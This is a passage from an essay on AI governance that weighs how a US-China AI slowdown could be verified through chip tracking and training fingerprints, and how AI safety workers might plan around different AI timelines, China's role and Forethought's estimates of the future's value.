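Amodei has since proposed a delay instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor. Anthropic already makes its own frontier models wait 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A waiting period addresses the danger of an intelligence explosion more directly than a cap on training does, and better algorithms don't make it less effective. But to enforce it across a border, an inspector would have to know when a model was finished and what its copies were doing afterwards,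 which is much harder to observe than a building full of chips.

### How each side could check

Inspectors could start by counting chips. A handful of companies make the processors and memory for almost all advanced AI chips, so their sales records could show roughly how many exist and who bought them. Inspectors could also check where each chip is by having a trusted computer send it a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. That wouldn't locate it exactly, but a few such computers in different places could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had left the region.

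Large data centres are hard to hide. At 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, 32,000 H100s would draw about 64 megawatts. Satellite images can show the substations and cooling equipment, and electricity records would show the demand. But from outside, a site training a forbidden model looks much like one running a model that answers customers' questions.

To tell them apart, inspectors would need to know what the chips had been doing. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, an AI governance researcher, proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The developer would later hand over records of its training runs, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the calculation and check the results against the fingerprints. If a chip's fingerprints matched no declared run, the developer would have left some of that chip's work out of its records.

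Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips took part in a forbidden run, the number they would have to check at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. A training run on 32,000 of them would use 1.1% of the total, so inspectors would need to check only about 260 chips.

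Inspecting a sample of chips works only if the list of chips is complete, because a sample can't include a chip nobody declared. Dispersed supply makes a complete list harder to compile. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 differ by about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, enough for about 40 simultaneous forbidden training runs. Developers can also split a run across several sites, which makes each site less conspicuous. If they rent machines abroad, inspections would involve more governments.

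Chips that China makes for itself are even harder to track. American officials can ask Nvidia and TSMC for their records, but they can't demand Huawei's. Hiding enough chips for one run would take less than 4% of Huawei's expected output in 2026, and 0.2 or 0.3% in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030. To track these chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese chip and memory factories, which Beijing regards as strategic. American export controls push China towards its own chips, so they may make a later agreement harder to check.

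China would have the same difficulty with America, on a larger scale. It can't see inside the companies that make most American chips, and American developers own many more of them. Amodei intended the embedded evaluators to make promises about pacing verifiable, but an American group such as METR working inside an American company wouldn't reassure Beijing. A real agreement would probably need Chinese inspectors in San Francisco and American ones in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. Each company would fear the inspectors were there to steal its methods or its model.

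Twenty years would be long enough to design chips that keep trustworthy records and to test inspection methods that don't expose secrets. But by then far more chips would exist, and many would come from factories not listed in any shared register. If governments had only two years, they would have to rely on sales records, satellites, informants and visits to the largest sites. Those might be enough for a short agreement about the biggest training runs, because those runs still need tens of thousands of chips from a few makers.

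### Terms that a country behind could accept

A country that is behind in AI will judge a proposed freeze by how it affects the gap with the leader. If AI might transform the world within two years, a two-year freeze could decide the outcome, and China would have good reason to refuse it. If transformative AI is twenty years away, a two-year freeze would do China little harm, but China would also have less reason to hurry into an agreement, because it can expect better terms once it has more chips. The leader has more reason to reach an agreement early, because its offers are worth most while it is still ahead.

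An agreement could let China close part of the gap with the United States in several ways. The United States might slow down first, as Hu Jintao wanted rich countries to do on climate. Limits could be equal for both countries and rise on a fixed schedule as each passed agreed safety tests. Or the United States could let China have more computing power for serving customers, in supervised data centres, in return for limits on training. American leaders currently object to letting China narrow the gap. Trump said in September that he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot". He put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than most measurements support.

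Other governments would want a say too. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that in 2025 Xi proposed a world organisation for AI, possibly based in Shanghai, while the United States opposed regulating AI through international bodies. A deal between only the United States and China would be quicker to negotiate, and they have nearly all the computing power behind frontier models. But even a limit agreed only by those two would involve other countries, because a register of chips would need help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

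### Parity or a clear leader

Nuclear history gives some support to the view that rivals reach agreements more easily when they are about equally strong. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It proposed international control of atomic energy but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. By then neither could hope to win an arms race, and equal limits looked fair to both.

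However, nuclear parity was unusually stable because a country that could already destroy its rival gained little from another hundred missiles. If AI speeds up AI research, a small advantage might grow quickly, and near-equality would then give each side a strong reason to cheat. The race models described earlier support this. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another of Thompson's experts, thinks the two countries do face a dilemma in which each races because the other might. But he doubts that superintelligence would let one country permanently dominate the other. If both governments shared that doubt, parity in AI would be more like parity in missiles. Bessent doesn't share it. According to Sheehan, he has said that it's all over if America loses AI to China.

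The rival view is that a clear leader doesn't need an agreement because it can slow down by itself, which avoids arguments over inspections and over whose view of the danger is right. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that China couldn't keep up without American help, so fear of being overtaken is a weaker reason to keep racing than it seems. Gan's model supports this, because in it a follower that learns mostly from the leader slows down when the leader stops.

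Anthropic, for example, delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-week delay would use up between a sixth and almost half of a lead of three to eight months. The mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would use up more, and it would recur with every generation of models.

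American rivals are a more immediate problem. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Congress could pass a law to hold them all back at once without Beijing's agreement, and this would probably be quicker than a treaty with inspections.

For the next two years, the case for the United States slowing down alone is therefore stronger than the case for an agreement, because China doesn't yet want a slowdown and no inspection system exists. Slowing down alone would gain months at most. Over a longer period, the American lead may shrink until neither country can risk stopping by itself, and an agreement would become the only way to slow down for long. Parity might make the terms easier to settle, but it would probably come with a large Chinese chip industry whose output outsiders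 can't count. By then, the two governments would need to have started developing inspection methods and chip records years earlier, while China still depended on foreign suppliers and the United States was still far enough ahead to wait.

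## Who can influence the developers, and which timelines to plan for

Most Western safety researchers know people at American AI companies and hardly anyone at Chinese ones. If a Chinese lead becomes more likely the longer transformative AI takes to arrive, a later arrival may leave these researchers with less influence over whoever builds it. Kokotajlo raised the question in 2020 because his timelines were getting shorter, and he and his colleagues were rethinking what to work on.

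### How an idea reaches a decision-maker

Kokotajlo thought he could improve the world mainly by producing ideas that pass from person to person until they reach someone important, such as a researcher building AI or an executive deciding whether to release it. His connections to such people in the United States were short and strong. A former boss, for example, lived in the same house as a top researcher at OpenAI. His ideas were also in English. He concluded that he was orders of magnitude more likely to do good in America than in China.

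A simple calculation shows how the difference could be that large. If each person passes an idea on with probability p, it survives n steps with probability pⁿ. An idea has a 9% chance of surviving two steps at 30% each, but a 0.16% chance of surviving four steps at 20% each, which is about 56 times lower. The numbers are invented, but they show how a few more steps, each somewhat less likely to succeed, can make an idea much less likely to get through.

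Kokotajlo expected his advantage to shrink within America too. He thought power over AI would move from OpenAI and DeepMind towards giant technology companies and government projects with prestigious academic advisers, and that more people would compete for the attention of those in charge.

The LessWrong member who disagreed with him about resources also rejected this argument. One person's share of America's influence over AI is so small that their influence can rise or fall regardless of the total, just as national income is a poor guide to one person's salary. The member said the same of the AI risk community, which did only a small part of American AI research. The member also found technical problems easier to solve than social ones, and so expected to matter most if a new insight proved decisive, whenever that happened.

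Kokotajlo's own career supports part of this reply. He worked at OpenAI and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that reached a very large audience. His influence changed greatly while America stayed in the lead. But the reply doesn't address what happens if America loses the lead to a developer such as DeepSeek, where a researcher who had become ten times as influential in San Francisco could still know nobody.

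The argument also applies to some kinds of influence more than others. A published safety method can spread without personal contact, but advice to delay a model, or a warning that its developer has misread a test, depends much more on whether the listener trusts the person giving it.

### Networks inside China

Chinese experts have networks of their own. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that Andrew Yao, arguably the country's most respected computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly called for a Chinese AI safety institute in July 2024.

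Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes how Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create a safety institute. The United States was about to host the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, and foreign contacts had said that China would need its own even to be considered for an invitation. Officials debated the idea for months and competed over who would run the institute. In February 2025 they launched the network of existing institutions described earlier, but Sheehan isn't sure it has any power beyond that of its members. Chinese experts had turned a foreign idea into government action within seven months, but the bureaucracy weakened the idea in the process.

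Sheehan also identifies the officials who would need persuading. The Cyberspace Administration of China writes and enforces most of the binding AI rules but has little experience of discussing technical matters with foreign officials. Xi Jinping's chief of staff chairs the Party commission above it. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy between ministries, though the government has never announced that role. The science ministry advises the leadership on where AI is heading.

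Sheehan finds that the people in China best placed to talk to Americans often have little real power, while powerful officials often lack the experience or desire to talk to them. A Western researcher who befriends a Chinese professor at a conference may therefore be several steps removed from anyone who could stop a training run. The problem is similar in America, where a researcher with many friends at Anthropic may know nobody in the White House.

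Warnings can also spread quickly through Chinese channels. In March 2026 China's national cybersecurity emergency team described security flaws in OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. A week later the Ministry of State Security published advice called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the phrase got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The advice covered leaks and misinformation rather than loss of control, but few Western essays on AI risk could reach that audience.

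Getting companies to act is harder. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that by October 2025 none of the Chinese companies that had signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them. Compliance was patchy in other countries too. DeepSeek did not sign a later round of Chinese commitments.

### Leverage at different dates

Leverage means how much good a given effort would do if transformative AI arrived at a given date. To compare two plans, a person has to combine leverage with probability:

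expected value of a plan = sum over dates of (probability of the date × leverage at that date).

People who favour planning for short timelines mostly argue that few others are ready for them. They also know which companies would probably build AI if it arrived soon, and with which methods, and some of them already work at those companies. *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, the LessWrong version of the 2020 question, collects several of these points. It adds that a war or another disaster could leave people unable to help before AI arrives, which is a reason to give less weight to plans for later dates.

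If transformative AI arrives later, people have more time to gain money, knowledge and seniority. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that many people in AI safety are still junior, and that the Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to listen to them. Delaney still thinks the reasons to focus on early arrival are slightly stronger, and suggests planning for the date by which one thinks transformative AI has about a 30% chance of arriving.

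*Timelines to what?* gives a numerical example. It starts with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then multiplies each period's share by a guess at leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
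| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The post applies this to someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree and then be 40% more effective until 2036. In a simple version of the calculation, starting work now scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 without the leverage weights, and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the weights, starting now scores 87 and the degree about 61.

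The result depends on the leverage figures, which are weak. They come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the post they may be completely wrong. If leverage after 2036 were 1 instead of 1/3, that period's share would rise from 13% to 31%. The figures also apply best to people with Western contacts, because they reflect how well those people know the likely developers. A researcher in Beijing who advises Chinese regulators might have more leverage after 2036 than before 2029.

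### Forethought's estimate of the future's value

Leverage also depends on how good the future would be if the effort succeeded. Forethought splits the benefit of reducing the risk of AI takeover into two parts:

benefit = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover.

If an AI takeover is equally preventable at two dates, preventing it matters more at the date when people would go on to build a better future. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought estimated how good the future would be without an AI takeover if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in getting close to the best possible future, and that this requires four things to go right. Each probability in the table assumes no AI takeover and success in the rows above it.

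| Chance of success | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme power concentration | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
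| **Published result** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| **Product of the four rows** | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme power concentration means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. The third row covers whether enough people with power have values that would lead them to a near-best future after careful thought. The fourth covers whether they avoid fixing their values too early, and whether people with different values can make deals that suit them all.

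Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.157, but the published result is 0.14. The error makes 2045 look worse than it should, but doesn't change how the dates rank. Using the displayed inputs, the future is worth 75% more if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2045. Using the published results, it is worth 93% more. MacAskill's figure for 2045 also has a small discrepancy, but it hardly matters.

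Taylor's results are several times higher than MacAskill's, mostly because of the third row. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people already broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism have good enough values. Only the ratios matter for choosing between dates, and both forecasters rank 2035 first.

### How China enters the calculation

Taylor gives China a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage at the three dates, and the United States 85%, 55% or 35%. If China dominates, she puts the chance of extreme power concentration at about 50%, for the kinds of reason covered in the discussion of who would hold power. If America dominates, the chance is 22%, 10% or 7%. For 2027 the total risk is

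0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.237,

which leaves the 76% in the table. The same sum leaves about 80% for 2035 and 73% for 2045, slightly below the 75% Taylor lists.

In 2027, almost four-fifths of the risk of a small group taking over comes from the United States, because it is so likely to dominate. In 2045, about nine-tenths comes from China. Someone who worries about this risk and expects AI very soon should worry mainly about American leaders and companies, even if they think a Chinese lead would be much more dangerous.

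MacAskill uses a different model, in which the chance that any country gains a decisive advantage falls from 90% to 75% to 60%, and the chance that the United States beats China to AGI falls from 95% to 80% to 50%. He also puts the risk of extreme concentration at 50% for China and 10–20% for the United States.

### If Chinese dominance were no more dangerous

The 50% figure for China is a judgement, and much of the case for an American lead depends on similar judgements. One way to test how much the figure matters is to replace it with the American figure for the same date. The note gives Taylor's American figures, but MacAskill's have to be worked out from the published results, which imply about 21%, 10% and 16% if extreme concentration happens only when one country dominates.

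| Assumption | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's inputs as displayed | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
| Taylor, American risk for both countries | 0.219 | 0.314 | 0.197 |
| MacAskill's inputs as displayed | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
| MacAskill, American risk for both countries | 0.044 | 0.073 | 0.047 |

On MacAskill's numbers, 2045 moves ahead of 2027 into second place. On Taylor's, 2045 stays last but gets much closer to 2027. In both cases 2035 remains first, so its rank doesn't depend on the claim that a Chinese government is more likely to let a few people take everything.

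But China also affects the results in other ways. Both forecasters say that a greater chance of Chinese dominance lowered their estimates in the third row, and Taylor thinks an open society, which she considers most likely in 2035, would help people reflect well. If 2045 had the 2035 figures in the last two rows, as well as the American risk of power concentration, the two dates would be practically tied. Taylor's result would be 0.319 for 2045 and 0.314 for 2035, and MacAskill's would be 0.070 for 2045 and 0.073 for 2035.

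This second test probably removes too much, because some concerns about 2045 have nothing to do with China. Taylor worries that AI-driven persuasion will corrupt people's values more on long timelines. She also suggested that Chinese dominance might help because people might need a state that controls information to protect them from such persuasion. But the test shows that 2035's advantage over 2045 depends mostly on the last two rows, which are also the hardest to check. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the fourth row.

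Assuming that only a near-best future counts also exaggerates the differences between dates. If every other outcome without an AI takeover were worth half as much as a near-best future, Taylor's results would be about 0.61, 0.64 and 0.58. The order would be the same, but the result for 2035 would be about 5% higher than for 2027, instead of 31% higher.

MacAskill and Taylor don't put much trust in their own ranking. They warn that "a slightly different model, or creating these estimates on a different day" could easily have put 2027 first. For example, 2027 would have come first if Taylor had guessed 66% instead of 50% for good reflection in that year. They had originally expected the latest dates to have the best futures, and changed their minds partly because they realized how much a longer wait raises the chance of Chinese dominance. They consider their main point to be that people should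 take the value of the future into account at all, which doesn't depend on the exact figures.

### Direct work now and funding later

The ratios can still help someone choose what to work on. Say a person could cut the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case. If 2027 and 2035 seem equally likely, they should focus on 2027 only if they could cut the chance in that case by more than about 1.3 points using Taylor's numbers, or 1.5 using MacAskill's. If 2027 seems half as likely as 2035, those thresholds double. Using the American risk of power concentration for China too raises the thresholds for equally likely dates to about 1.4 and 1.6.

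Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy staff who can start immediately may well pass this test. A short timeline leaves no time to train many newcomers, so people who already understand the problem matter more. An engineer at an American company with a good chance of building the first system to automate AI research could reduce the risk within months by improving the monitoring of AI agents there. However, the note came out in January 2026, and anyone starting now has only about a year before the end of 2027.

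Money is less useful at short notice. Forethought doubts that anyone could spend tens of billions of dollars well in the time available, and suggests that funders plan for timelines closer to 2035. A slower transition might also let them pay for large numbers of AI researchers that people can still control. These would be much easier to hire than human researchers, because a funder could run as many copies as it could afford.

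Funders who wait need to consider where their money is invested. Much of the AI safety community's wealth is tied to the leading AI companies, which are American. If Chinese companies overtook them, or an AI boom collapsed, that wealth could shrink just when the community needed to work in a country where it had few contacts. Funders saving for 2045 have a good reason to hold other assets, even if they expect American AI companies to do well over the next few years.

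Work on what happens after people avoid an AI takeover, such as preventing coups, may have the most leverage on still longer timelines. Forethought thinks people are more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives later, so this work is less likely to be wasted. But it expects the safety community to lose influence if governments take control of AI projects, and even more if development moves to China. If America dominates, the danger of a coup is greatest early, so protections that companies and legislators put in place in the next two years would suit that case.

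In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a wide range of dates, so the whole field doesn't need to choose a single one. His middle estimate for transformative AI is 2038, but he told the interviewer Wiblin that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He sees about a 20% chance that it arrives within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect would keep about 80% of the value it would have had if its author could ignore AI timelines. He thinks people working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take this long.

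A commenter on *Broad Timelines* replies that most people should still focus on short timelines, partly because work planned for short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer. That seems right for research on monitoring AI agents, but less so for personal contacts at an American company that might no longer be in the lead by then. Delaney says that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is generally easier than the reverse, but that some long-term work, such as building a community, can't be rushed at the end.

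### Building safety expertise in China

Building safety expertise in China can't be rushed, because a student who becomes interested in the subject may need several years of training and several more to reach a senior position. In 2022, simeon_c was 80% confident that building a safety community in China would be a more promising strategy if AGI arrived after 2030 than if it arrived earlier. Forethought also considers this work more valuable on longer timelines, both because it takes so long and because China's attitude is more likely to matter then.

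Suppose 100 Chinese safety researchers started work at the end of 2026 and their number grew by 10% a year. That is the low end of the growth Forethought reports for the effective altruism community, from which much of the Western safety field developed. There would be 110 researchers by the end of 2027, about 240 by 2035 and about 610 by 2045. If the first 100 started five years later, there would be 38% fewer at any date after that. Taylor's estimate of the chance of Chinese dominance also rises fivefold between 2027 and 2045, so there would be more researchers when they were more likely to be needed.

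This comparison exaggerates the advantage of late dates, since the 600th researcher probably adds less than the 60th. It also leaves out that, while China is behind, Chinese experts could tell officials whether an American warning was credible or check whether a Chinese developer had contained its agents. If AI research is automated in America next year, Chinese developers might be only months behind, and Beijing would need advisers who already understood the danger.

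AI safety research in China is already growing from a small base. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, and 11 research groups wrote a large share of them. In a field this small, a few good jobs or one new research group could make a noticeable difference. Attitudes can also change fairly quickly. The Carnegie Endowment described a significant shift in how Chinese experts discussed AI safety in the two years to August 2024.

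Foreign donors can do only part of this because Chinese law limits foreign non-profits. They can more easily pay for joint research or for Chinese students to visit laboratories abroad. In 2026 Concordia AI held a forum in Shanghai where Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent Western scientists warning about AI, appeared alongside Zhou Bowen, whose working group writes China's AI safety standards. Western ideas could reach Chinese regulators much more directly through an event like that than by the route Kokotajlo imagined.

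Foreign support could also backfire. simeon_c warned that if Westerners presented AI safety as a contest between America and China, Chinese developers might dismiss it as something domineering Americans wanted to impose on them. Chinese state media reacted similarly to Amodei's call for a slowdown. A Chinese researcher known for promoting a foreign campaign might lose access to the officials who matter most.

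Safety research can also make AI models more useful, for example by making them follow instructions more reliably, so some of it would help Chinese developers catch up. American safety research has the same side effect, and much of it is already public. Donors could reduce this effect by funding tests of deception and loss of control, or people who can check a developer's safety claims, instead of general work on reliability.

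A large funder can have reason to spend some money on Chinese safety work now even if it doesn't expect China to lead. In the discussion under the 2022 post, simeon_c expected AGI fairly soon but still wanted funders to support this work as a hedge. Individuals can't divide their effort as widely, and simeon_c thought they should usually pick a date and try to finish their part of the problem by then. That date might be 2027 for an engineer at an American laboratory, while a student in Beijing who has just become interested in AI safety could reasonably plan for 2035 or later.
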